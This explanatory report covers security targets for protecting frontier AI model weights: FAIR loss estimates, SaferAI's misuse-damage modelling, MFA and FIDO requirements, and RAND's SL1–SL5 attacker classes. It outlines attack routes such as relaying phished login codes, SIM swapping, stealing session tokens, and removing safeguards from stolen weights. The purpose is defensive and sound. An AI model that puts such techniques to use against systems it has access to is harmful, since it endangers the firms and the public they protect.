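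- About 3.6 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point
- 0.18 thefts a year × 0.036 = 0.0065, or about 0.65 percent a year

The same calculation for other amounts gives the curve in the middle column below. The right-hand column uses a larger sigma.

| Loss in one year above | Chance with sigma 1.665 | Chance with sigma 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 16% | 16% |
| $5 million | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| $20 million | 3.6% | 4.3% |
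| $50 million | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| $100 million | 0.65% | 1.2% |
| $500 million | 0.05% | 0.19% |

These figures count only the most expensive theft in each year. The firm will rarely suffer two thefts in one year, so the curve for the yearly total is nearly the same.

To read the curve, a manager picks an amount and looks up the chance of losing more than that in a year. With sigma at 1.665, the firm loses more than $100 million in about one year in 150, so it meets a limit of 1 percent a year at that amount. A manager can also pick a chance and look up the amount. The firm has a 5 percent chance of losing more than about $13 million in a year, so that amount is the 95th percentile.

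The area under the curve for the yearly total equals the expected annual loss, so a cap on expected annual loss limits the area but does not determine the curve's shape.

### When the tail decides the verdict

Suppose a second analyst accepts the firm's theft rate and the median cost of $5 million but sets sigma at 2.0. The mean cost of a theft rises to about $37 million and the expected annual loss rises to about $6.7 million, so the firm fails to meet the cap.

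The two analysts largely agree about the losses the firm is likely to see. The middle half of thefts cost between $1.6 million and $15 million with sigma at 1.665, and between $1.3 million and $19 million with sigma at 2.0. The firm would need records of about 50 thefts to tell the two values apart with ordinary statistical confidence, which would take more than 250 years at 0.18 thefts a year. Even with the lower sigma, over half of the expected loss comes from the worst 1 percent of years, so the verdict depends on rare, large losses that nobody has observed.

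Insurance hardly helps, because the policy covers the middle of the loss distribution and stops where the large losses begin. It pays between $5 million and $25 million per theft, which lowers the expected annual loss by about $1.0 million with the lower sigma and $1.1 million with the higher one. After insurance, and ignoring the premium, the firm expects to lose $2.6 million or $5.5 million a year, so the analysts still disagree.

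Bankruptcy limits the owners' losses to the $400 million the firm is worth. If the second analyst counts every larger loss as $400 million, the expected annual loss drops from $6.7 million to about $4.9 million and the firm passes again, even though its security hasn't improved. The analyst has left out the damage that creditors and customers would bear.

The most common answer to this problem is a second limit on rare large losses. Peters and Eian's framework also allows for tail measures, although it counts them in incidents and not in dollars. Peters and Eian name value at risk, which is another term for a percentile, and expected shortfall, the average over the worst outcomes beyond that percentile. The firm could add either to its cap on the mean, or fix one point on the exceedance curve. These measures differ a lot in how strongly they react to sigma:

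| Measure for the firm | Sigma 1.665 | Sigma 2.0 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $3.6 million | $6.7 million | 85% |
| 95th percentile | $13 million | $16 million | about 20% |
| Chance of losing more than $100 million | 0.65% | 1.2% | 86% |
| Average of the worst 1 percent of years | $190 million | $440 million | about 130% |

The 95th percentile is the most stable measure because it lies in a part of the distribution where the analysts agree, but for the same reason it doesn't measure ruin. The average loss in the worst years describes ruin best, but it also depends most on guesswork. So a second limit doesn't make the verdict more certain, but it does force the analysts to state what they believe about large losses, which they can hide when they report only a single average.

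The firm could instead use a safety margin and require its estimate to stay below half the cap. It would then have to bring the estimated loss down to $2.5 million, or at most 0.125 thefts a year at $20 million each. If sigma turns out to be 2.0, the true expected loss would be about $4.6 million, still under the cap. But a sigma of 2.5 would put it at $14 million, well over the cap, since the margin covers only underestimates of up to a factor of two.

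The firm can also report a range, such as "$3.6 million to $6.7 million, depending on sigma". This shows the uncertainty most accurately but is the least useful as a target, because the cap lies inside the range. The firm has to add a rule, for example that the analysts must be 90 percent sure that the expected loss is below $5 million. The firm would fail that rule, because the experts' ranges for stolen credentials left roughly a one-in-six chance that the expected loss from this route alone exceeds the cap.

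The best wording probably combines these remedies and fixes the disputed value before anyone calculates a result. The firm could set sigma at 2.0 in the target, cap the expected loss at $5 million, and cap the chance of losing more than $100 million at 1 percent a year. In the criminal scenario, the firm would exceed both limits today, but it would meet them if it reduced thefts by a quarter, from 0.18 to 0.135 a year. The sigma of 2.0 would still be a judgement, but analysts could no longer change it to get a better result.

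### Harm to people outside the firm

All of these limits concern the firm's own losses, and FAIR counts harm to outsiders only where it costs the firm money. A firm can therefore meet its cap without reporting the harm to outsiders, even when that harm is larger than the loss the cap covers. Suppose criminals use the stolen model to cause $50 million of extra damage before equally capable models become freely available. With 0.18 thefts a year, the expected harm to outsiders is $9 million a year, two and a half times the firm's own expected loss.

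A cap on public harm counts only the extra harm a theft causes, which developers call marginal risk. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, the theft adds little harm, however dangerous the model is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers measure marginal risk from different baselines, including human performance, so two firms' figures may not be comparable. A firm that wants such a cap should write the baseline into the target.

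It would also need a better figure than an invented $50 million. In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published the most detailed public attempt at such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The scenarios range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state unit that steals missile designs.

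Each scenario multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. This is close to FAIR, except that the damage falls on society and not on the model's developer. The clearest example concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until it pays, in attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Without useful AI, the baseline is:

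- 10 criminal groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4 percent success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The $0.8 million consists of about $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom, assuming that 30 percent of victims pay an average of $550,000.

The next step is to estimate how AI changes each factor. The SaferAI team used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Cybench, which contains hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws. They asked cybersecurity experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all easier ones. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in a workshop, and then revised their answers. The team combined the results using a Monte Carlo simulation.

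The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part, covering only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate experts in five roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst. The team also ran the ransomware scenario with the simulated experts so it could compare their answers with those of the human experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI of the kind available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. For small-firm ransomware, the simulated experts' most likely figure was about $103 million a year, with a 5th percentile of $8.8 million and a 95th of $1.75 billion. For an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks, the most likely figure was about $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. No single factor explained the increases across scenarios.

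When the top of a range is 200 times its bottom, we can't use it to tell whether anyone meets a cap. The estimates also depend on the choice of expert, because the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten. The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the damage are also suspect. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the simulated experts, whose ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the average. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

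The baseline has some outside support. If all ransomware affiliates earned what the model implies for these ten groups, total ransom payments would be about $600 million a year, while a blockchain analysis company counted $813 million in 2024. No comparable check exists for the effect of AI. The closest is a small test in the methodology paper, in which Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities in a baseline before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that one reviewer read carefully, but it can't show that experts predict the effect of AI correctly.

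The methodology is meant to produce claims of the form "X percent probability of more than $Y" in annual damage. The simulation varies only the experts' estimates and leaves out random variation from year to year, so the result is not a point on an exceedance curve. A 5 percent chance of more than $1.75 billion means a 5 percent chance that average annual damage exceeds that amount, and damage in a single year could be far higher. Both papers acknowledge that this approach handles extreme losses poorly, and the methodology paper recommends a separate model for them.

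The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. This assumption fits theft better than ordinary misuse, because customers of a hosted model have to get past its safeguards, while a thief who runs a copy can remove them. To estimate the harm from a theft, the firm would still have to work out how much more harm criminals could do with the stolen copy than with the models they already have.

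Even a rough estimate of harm can be used to convert a limit on public harm into a security target. Murray and colleagues suggest scaling a general limit down to the modelled scenario, working out how strong the safeguards must be to stay below it, and then measuring the safeguards. If the firm accepted at most $5 million a year of expected harm to outsiders and each theft caused $50 million of such harm, it could allow at most 0.1 thefts a year. Its current rate of 0.18 thefts a year would exceed that limit, although it meets the cap on the firm's own losses.

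### Numerical limits in nuclear power and aviation

Other industries have set limits on harm to the public for decades. In the UK nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

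Engineers cannot observe a new aircraft for a billion hours before approving it, so they calculate its crash rate from the failure rates of parts they can test. If a crash requires three independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in a thousand hours, the combined chance is one in a billion. This calculation can be wrong for security controls because an attacker may be able to disable several at once. If three controls each stop 999 attempts in 1,000, but the same administrator's password switches off all three, an attacker's chance of success is far higher than one in a billion.

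In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic guarantees, meaning hard requirements that rule out certain events. They want the same for AI but concede that developers can't yet give strong guarantees about models whose inner workings they don't understand. In one arrangement they describe, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

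The best argument for numerical limits is that the alternatives are hard to enforce. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", which describes help with biological weapons, cannot be enforced consistently without numbers. A capability threshold also does not show how much the safeguards reduce the risk, and therefore whether they are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers state the largest risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

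Another advantage of numbers is that they can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from an attack by ten and the recorded damage doesn't change, the modelers have to look for the mistake. They could defend a prediction of "significantly more" damage after almost any outcome.

The main objection to a cap is that the loss estimates aren't reliable enough to base it on. The SaferAI ranges are one example. The inputs also change quickly. In one survey that Murray and colleagues used, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, so a cap based on the earlier data would have been out of date within a year. A precise cap could then reward the developer with the most optimistic analyst. Touzet and colleagues add that the tolerable level of risk is a subjective choice, which they leave to policymakers.

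*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The expected loss would then be infinite at any probability above zero, so any cap would rule out a system with a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe just as it would one with a one-in-ten chance.

To avoid multiplying by infinity, the paper adopts the principle behind much UK safety regulation that operators must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies. This replaces the numerical threshold with a judgement about cost. It also works less well where the harm is unlimited, because almost any safeguard then seems worth its price.

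UK nuclear regulation uses both approaches. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and an operator between the two limits has to show that it has done what is reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. A band would suit AI better than a single limit, because an estimate near a single limit could fall on either side by chance. But the nuclear band spans a factor of 100 and the SaferAI estimate for ransomware spans a factor of 200, so the same system could plausibly lie below the lower limit or above the upper one.

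## Requiring multi-factor authentication for access to a model

In the firm's FAIR estimate, stolen staff passwords lead to 0.15 of the 0.18 thefts a year. MFA is the usual defence against stolen passwords, and a firm doesn't need to estimate an attacker's skill or the cost of a theft to check whether its systems require it. The firm's managers have proposed the rule "We require MFA for model access." How much this rule protects the weights depends on the kind of MFA and on what the managers mean by "access".

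### What counts as a second factor

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, sort evidence of identity into something the user knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). A password plus the name of a first pet doesn't count as multi-factor authentication, because the user knows both and a thief can trick someone into revealing both in the same way.

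A common second factor is a one-time code, so that someone who has only the password can't log in. The firm can send the code by text message, or an app on the employee's phone can compute it. The app and the server share a secret number and combine it with the current time to get the same six digits, which usually change every 30 seconds.

But a person can read the code and type it into the wrong website. A phishing attack on an engineer with such an app goes like this:

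1. The engineer follows a link to a copy of the firm's login page at a similar address.
2. The engineer types the password, and the fake site immediately enters it on the real one.
3. The real site requests a code, and the fake site shows the engineer the same request.
4. The engineer types the code, and the fake site forwards it before it expires.
5. The real site opens a session, which the attacker now controls.

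Codes sent by text message can also be stolen through SIM swapping, in which a criminal gets the phone company to move the victim's number to a different SIM card and then receives the codes. RAND (2024), in its benchmark for protecting model weights, cites a press report that officials accused one SIM-swapping ring of stealing $400 million in cryptocurrency from a US company.

### A login that a fake site can't reuse

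FIDO (Fast Identity Online) is a family of login standards that replace the code with a digital signature. When the engineer registers a hardware key with the firm's login site, the device creates two linked numbers. The private key stays in the device, and the site stores the public key. The device also records the site's address. A later login has five steps:

1. The site sends the browser a random number, called a challenge, that is valid for this login only.
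2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site to which it is really connected.
3. The engineer enters a PIN or a fingerprint and touches the device.
4. The device finds the private key for that address and uses it to sign the challenge and the address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the challenge and the address are correct.

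On a fake site, the login fails at step 4 because the device has no private key for the fake address. Even if the site fools the engineer, they have no code to give away. An attacker also can't reuse a recorded signature, because each login has a new challenge.

The device proves possession, and the PIN or fingerprint is the second factor. If the engineer only has to touch the device, there is no second factor, so the firm also needs to require a password.

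A passkey is a FIDO credential that is usually stored on a phone or laptop. Many passkey services copy it to the user's other devices through a cloud account. This helps people who lose their phones, but anyone who takes over the cloud account may also get the passkey.

### NIST's assurance levels

To describe these methods, a private firm can adopt the three authentication assurance levels (AALs) that NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out for people who log in to US government systems. The description of AAL1 below follows a summary of the previous edition by Authsignal, a login-software company.

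| Level | What the user has to prove | Resistance to phishing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor | Not required | Password |
| AAL2 | Two different factors | The system must offer a resistant option | Password and app code |
| AAL3 | Two different factors, one of them a cryptographic key that nobody can export | Required | Hardware key and PIN |

NIST requires an AAL2 system to offer a phishing-resistant method, but an engineer could still log in by typing codes. A firm that wants to rule out the attack described above therefore has to make the phishing-resistant method compulsory or require AAL3. Passkeys that a cloud service copies between devices don't meet AAL3, because their keys can leave the device.

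### How many attacks MFA stops

Meyer and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, made the largest comparison of business accounts with and without MFA. They studied users of Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's login service for organisations, between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed the logs of a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and decided which ones an attacker had entered. The team then extrapolated to all accounts by dividing the confirmed cases by the estimated share of the population that the reviewed group represents, a method epidemiologists use for under-reported behaviour such as drug use.

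| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised accounts that reviewers confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated compromised accounts in the population | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of accounts compromised | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The risk reduction is 1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071, or 99.22 percent.

Much of that figure comes from the extrapolation. There were ten times as many confirmed cases without MFA as with it, but almost 120 times as many estimated cases, because the team multiplied the cases with MFA by about 39 and those without by about 466. The two populations are of similar size, so the confirmed cases alone would suggest a reduction of about 90 percent. The larger figure may well be right, since reviewers have fewer reasons to look at an account without MFA, but it is a less direct measurement than its two decimal places imply.

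The study was also observational. An organisation that switches on MFA probably takes other precautions as well, and the estimated effect of MFA includes the effect of those precautions.

A smaller test in the same study avoids most of these problems. Meyer and colleagues examined 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords over the 30 days before anyone discovered the leak. In 7,861 cases, the account had MFA and an attacker was known to have tried the password. MFA stopped 98.56 percent of these attacks, and about 113 succeeded. Since these attackers already had the correct password, nearly all of them would probably have got in without MFA.

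The failure rate was 1.66 percent for text messages, 0.99 percent for codes from Microsoft's app and 0.97 percent for its approval notifications. Text messages therefore stopped about 98.3 percent of attacks, and both app methods stopped about 99.0 percent. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8 percent less effective because they compare failure rates. They gave no separate result for FIDO keys, so the study doesn't measure how much a firm gains from them.

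Meyer and colleagues report that in a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, login challenges and MFA stopped 100 percent of automated attacks, 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted attacks. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) attributes the first two figures to codes sent by text message. Google counted only attacked accounts, so its percentages aren't comparable with Microsoft's 99.22 percent, which covers all accounts, including the many that nobody attacked.

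The 76 percent figure is the most relevant of these for a firm with valuable weights, because a gang that wants a particular model will choose its victims and keep trying, while most attacks on ordinary business accounts are opportunistic. If one in four targeted attacks gets through, a few determined attempts will probably be enough.

A popular statistic, the share of compromised accounts that lacked MFA, is close to useless as evidence that MFA works, because it depends on how many accounts have MFA. Microsoft has put this share at 99.9 percent, and Meyer and colleagues put it at 99.17 percent for 2022. If only 1 percent of accounts had MFA and it did nothing, 99 percent of compromised accounts would still lack it.

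### Attacks that go around the login

After a user logs in, the site gives the browser a token, which the browser sends with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Malicious software on the engineer's laptop can copy the token, which lets an attacker continue the session from another computer. A FIDO key doesn't prevent this, because the token is stolen after login. Shorter sessions limit the damage, and so does requiring users to prove their identity again before each sensitive action.

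Attackers can also exploit account recovery. People lose their security keys, so every firm needs a way to replace them, and an attacker can call the help desk and pretend to be a locked-out engineer. If the help desk resets the account after asking only for a date of birth, anyone who knows that date can get in, even if the normal login requires multiple factors.

MFA also does not stop an employee who steals the weights with their own key. RAND's SL2 measures are not meant to stop insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

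The absence of MFA mattered in the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected tens of millions of background-check records. According to RAND, attackers based in China got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2016 that the agency could have delayed or perhaps prevented the theft if it had enforced MFA when it first learned that attackers were after those records. An MFA rule limited to the agency's own employees would not have covered the stolen account.

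### What "access to the model" can mean

The managers' rule isn't testable yet. One assessor might try the staff chat page, find that it demands a hardware key, and pass the firm. Another might find a training program that reads the weights with a password somebody saved in a file two years ago, and fail it. Both would have applied the rule correctly, because "model access" covers at least five activities:

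| Activity | What people do | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weight files | Researchers open or copy them | Servers load them to answer requests |
| Administering the cluster | Administrators change machines and permissions | Scripts start, stop and back up machines |
| Changing training code | Engineers write and approve changes | A build system tests and installs them |
| Internal chat with the model | Staff ask questions | Internal tools send requests |
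| Customer API calls | Customers log in to create keys | Customers' programs send requests with those keys |

An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which one program uses another.

These activities carry very different risks. Someone who chats with the model sees only its outputs, and would need a great many of them to imitate it. An administrator may never open a weight file but can give any account permission to do so. An engineer whose account can't read the weights can still add one line to the training code that sends them elsewhere, a risk that is easy to overlook.

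### Access by software

MFA suits only the cases in the middle column of the table. A program can't provide a fingerprint, and if it stores both a password and a second secret on the same machine, an attacker who breaks into the machine gets both. Most programs identify themselves with an API key or a token, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. Three controls can replace MFA.

Short-lived credentials give a thief less time to use them. If a firm replaces a key every 90 days, a key stolen at a random moment remains valid for another 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a token that lasts one hour. The benefit is smaller if the thief still controls the machine that receives the tokens, because it will keep getting new ones.

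Workload identity removes the stored secret. The computing platform starts a program from approved code and issues a signed statement that identifies it. The storage system checks the signature and the program's permissions before giving it access to the weights. Engineers don't hold a password for the program, so an attacker can't steal one from them. But anyone who can alter the approved code or the platform's settings can obtain the program's access, so the firm has to protect the people who can make those changes.

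Multi-party approval requires a second person to agree to a change. At SL3, RAND asks for at least two people to approve updates to sensitive code and stresses that nobody should be able to bypass the approval, for example through a "force submit" option. This control also works against a single dishonest insider.

The same distinction applies to customers' programs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend MFA for third-party access, "such as through APIs". Taken literally, this would require a person to approve every call. The firm can instead require MFA when a customer logs in to create or change an API key, and limit how much anyone can do with the key.

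An AI coding agent that works inside an engineer's open session can do whatever the engineer can, even if the engineer proved their identity hours ago and has since left. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends giving each agent its own identity, limiting its tools to those its task needs, and documenting its privileged access as a firm would for a user. If an agent has its own identity, the firm can also deny it access to the model's weights without removing the engineer's access.

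### What the published guides ask for

A firm could copy authentication clauses from four documents: RAND's benchmark, a separate AI security guide from RAND, the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, and the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. Sotiropoulos wrote the last of these for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as a guide to the government's voluntary code.

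| Document | MFA for people | Controls for software and code |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, benchmark | SL1: any MFA, including text messages, for all devices and accounts with sensitive access. SL2: FIDO or hardware keys for sensitive interactions | SL3: no third-party service can reach the weights, and two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| RAND, AI security guide | MFA for all cloud data access and for entry to critical areas | Encryption and secret managers for API keys |
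| Sotiropoulos | MFA and role-based permissions for sensitive data | Role-based permissions and approvals for updates through automated pipelines |
| Cloud Security Alliance | MFA at least for privileged users and sensitive data, phishing-resistant "where possible" for high-risk systems | Digital certificates or an equivalent, short-lived credentials, and an inventory of machine identities with named owners |

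RAND's benchmark is the most precise. It defines sensitive interactions as direct access to the weights, to code that can access them, and to any code or settings that affect the system's security, so it covers an engineer who edits training code. At SL2, users have to repeat the FIDO login for every sensitive interaction, or at least for any that comes more than a short time after the last login (RAND suggests 60 seconds). Researchers who work with the weights all day would find this tiresome, but less so at SL3, where most of them work through restricted interfaces and few people have direct access to the weights.

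RAND's AI security guide lists encryption and role-based restrictions for model weights, but not multi-factor authentication (MFA). A role-based restriction determines which accounts may read a file, but doesn't verify that the person using the account is its owner. The guide's clause on cloud data covers MFA, but applies only to weights that the firm keeps in a cloud.

Sotiropoulos applies the same controls to confidential weights as to other sensitive data and leaves standards bodies to decide how to verify those controls. The UK code itself calls for "proportionate" protection of weights, which is sensible but gives an assessor nothing to check.

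The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance is the broadest, including advice on third parties, recovery and departing staff. But it accepts temporary codes sent by email as a second factor, and an attacker may be able to read those after stealing one more password. It also tells firms that can't use MFA for some administrative access to register the risk formally, so a firm could follow this advice and still have administrators whom a thief can impersonate with just a password.

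### A requirement that can fail

The firm can combine the strictest parts of these documents into one requirement. The time limits below for tokens and reviews are invented, and another firm could reasonably choose different ones.

1. **Scope.** The requirement covers every account, including those of contractors and suppliers, through which a person can read or copy the weights, administer the machines that store or run them, or change code or settings that affect access to them.
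2. **Method.** Each person logs in at AAL3 with a hardware FIDO key and a PIN. The login system refuses every other method. The person repeats the login before any sensitive action that comes more than 60 seconds after the last one.
3. **Software.** Each program that can read the weights has its own identity, a named owner and credentials that expire within one hour. Two people approve any change to its code or permissions.
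4. **Recovery.** Two members of the security team check a person's identity face to face before they replace a key. They end all of that person's open sessions at the same time.
5. **Exceptions.** There are none. An account that can't use the method loses the access listed in clause 1 until it can. Two emergency accounts have their own hardware keys in separate safes, and the security team reviews every use within one working day.
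6. **Evidence.** Every day, someone outside the team that manages the accounts compares a list of all accounts with access to the list of accounts that enforce the method. Every month, a tester tries to log in to a sample of them with a password only.
7. **Threshold.** The firm passes if no account in scope can log in by another method and no program breaks clause 3.

This requirement doesn't cover internal chat. The firm can protect it with ordinary MFA under a separate rule, so that a problem with a chat account doesn't count as a failure to protect the weights. Customer accounts need a separate rule for the same reason.

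Clause 5 is likely to cause the most argument. Managers usually want the power to grant exceptions, since a lost key could otherwise stop urgent work. The emergency accounts solve this problem without weakening the requirement, because they use the same kind of key. The firm should also give every administrator a spare key, which costs much less than an hour of downtime.

### When 99 percent is a fail

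Suppose the firm has 400 staff accounts, 396 of which require MFA. The other four belong to administrators. The security team reports 99 percent coverage, while an assessor who applies the requirement records a fail.

The score depends heavily on which accounts the team counts. Suppose 50 of the 400 accounts can read the weights, including all 12 administrators.

| Accounts counted | With MFA | Score |
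|---|---|---|
| All staff accounts | 396 of 400 | 99% |
| Accounts that can read the weights | 46 of 50 | 92% |
| Administrators | 8 of 12 | 67% |

All three scores measure the same four gaps. The team could raise the top score without fixing any of these gaps. If the firm hired 100 salespeople and gave each a chat account with MFA, coverage would rise to 99.2 percent.

Microsoft's rates give a rough idea of how much the four accounts matter. Over a period of about five months, the expected number of compromised accounts is:

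- 396 accounts with MFA × 0.0079% = 0.031
- 4 accounts without MFA × 1.0071% = 0.040

On these figures, more than half of the expected break-ins come through 1 percent of the accounts. Closing the four gaps would cut the expected number of break-ins from about 0.072 to 0.032. The real difference is probably larger, because Microsoft's rates describe ordinary business accounts and attackers prefer to target administrators. A break-in to an administrator's account also does more harm, because it gives access to every copy of the weights, while a salesperson's account gives access only to a chat window.

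Under a strict pass mark, a firm with four exceptions and a firm with 300 both fail, so a manager who can't reach zero this quarter has little reason to reduce 300 to 50. Firms also have an incentive to hide exceptions, for instance by relabelling an administrator's account as a "service account", which the MFA count leaves out. Clause 3 makes this relabelling less useful because service accounts have to meet their own conditions.

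The firm can avoid most of this by reporting the verdict and listing the exceptions, as in "Failed: four administrator accounts, the oldest open for 45 days". The board then learns how far the firm is from passing and which accounts to ask about.

Fixing the four accounts may take less than a day. Suppose two belong to administrators who lost their keys, and old backup scripts use the other two. The firm can suspend the two administrators' access until they have new keys, and move the scripts to workload identities that can only make encrypted backups. Before it records a pass, it should also search the logs of all four accounts, because an earlier intruder may have created another account that they could still use after the new keys are issued.

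## Setting a target by security level

Even perfect MFA protects only the login. A thief can also exploit a flaw in the software, bribe a technician or carry a disk out of the building. A security level covers all these routes in one target, because it applies to everything a given class of attacker can do.

The best-known scale comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at companies that build the most capable AI models. Most of the others came from government or the security industry. With their help, the researchers defined five classes of attacker, listed the attacks each might use, and drew up a set of controls to stop each class.

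### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5. Each security level has the same number as the class it should stop.

| Class | Operations in the class | Level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack everyone at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | SL3 |
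| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | SL4 |
| OC5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than people. An intelligence service's attack on a firm is OC4 if the firm is one of a hundred routine targets, but OC5 if the service's government makes the firm's model a top priority. To choose its level, a firm therefore has to list its enemies and judge how badly each of them wants the model, which may change with the next release.

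RAND's definitions are cautious. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND gives no percentage for either phrase, and a firm cannot have a foreign intelligence service test its defenses. So each level also has a benchmark, a list of the minimum controls that RAND expects. A firm that writes "SL3" into a target should specify whether it means thwarting the attackers or having the listed controls, because a system could have every control and still lose its weights to a criminal gang.

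### How the experts rated the attacks

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover. An attack made the list if the researchers found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that never became public.

The experts rated how feasible each attack is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They saw provisional ratings, objected to those they thought wrong, and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

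For example, RAND (2024) estimated in its announcement of the study that an amateur would have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software used to train and run a model, while the most capable states would have a more than 80 percent chance.

These chances apply to one operation by the attackers in the class who are best at that attack. The victim is an average technology company whose only defences are those of SL1 and any specific defence the attack aims to overcome. The attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remain.

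The invented firm therefore can't use the 80 percent as a susceptibility in its FAIR estimate, because its defences are better than SL1 and one successful step isn't a theft. Even a low rating isn't very reassuring, because several attackers may try. If five gangs independently try an attack that works 15 percent of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56 percent.

RAND assigned each control against a particular attack to the lowest level whose attackers have a rating above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks have a rating of 1 for OC1 to OC3 and a higher one for OC4 or OC5, so a firm that aims for SL3 can omit controls against them. If a rating of 1 means a chance below 20 percent, as the example suggests, this cut-off is lenient, because the benchmark for a level could omit a control against an attack that works one time in six.

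The ratings for states may also be too low. National security experts told the researchers that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. The price of an attack is a poor guide too. An analyst might price a tool that breaks into a web browser at $500,000, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

### What changes from SL2 to SL5

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The table shows some of what RAND adds at each step.

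| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | On servers only, never on laptops | On dedicated devices under central management | In isolated storage, with a hardware limit on the output rate | On a completely isolated network, except in production |
| How staff reach them | After a strong login, with a log of sensitive actions | Through software that makes copying difficult | Through specialised hardware | Only under supervision |
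| Insiders | No protection intended | A programme against insider threats | Occasional integrity tests of staff | Personal protection for people who handle secrets |
| Tests | Mandatory outside reviews | An elite outside team with access to designs and code | Automated and manual attempts to extract the weights | A search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |
| Independent layers of security | No set number | 2 | 4 | 8 |

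SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. At SL3, the firm has to assume that an attacker is already inside or knows of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. At SL4, the firm stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres.

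The limit on output rate slows the theft of weights, and it offers more protection in hardware than in software. Suppose the firm's weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If a device on the only connection lets out at most one megabyte a second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, during which someone may notice it. The model can still serve customers, since a megabyte holds well over 100,000 words of text. An intruder who controls the machine could switch off a limit set in software.

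Extra layers help only to the extent that they are independent. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through each layer, two independent layers let through 1 percent of attacks, four let through 0.01 percent, and eight let through one in 100 million. But if there is also a 1 percent chance that the attacker can defeat every layer at once, for example through a corrupt administrator with access to all of them, the overall chance of success is about 2 percent with two layers and about 1 percent with four or eight. A firm that reports "eight layers" should therefore also report any weaknesses the layers share.

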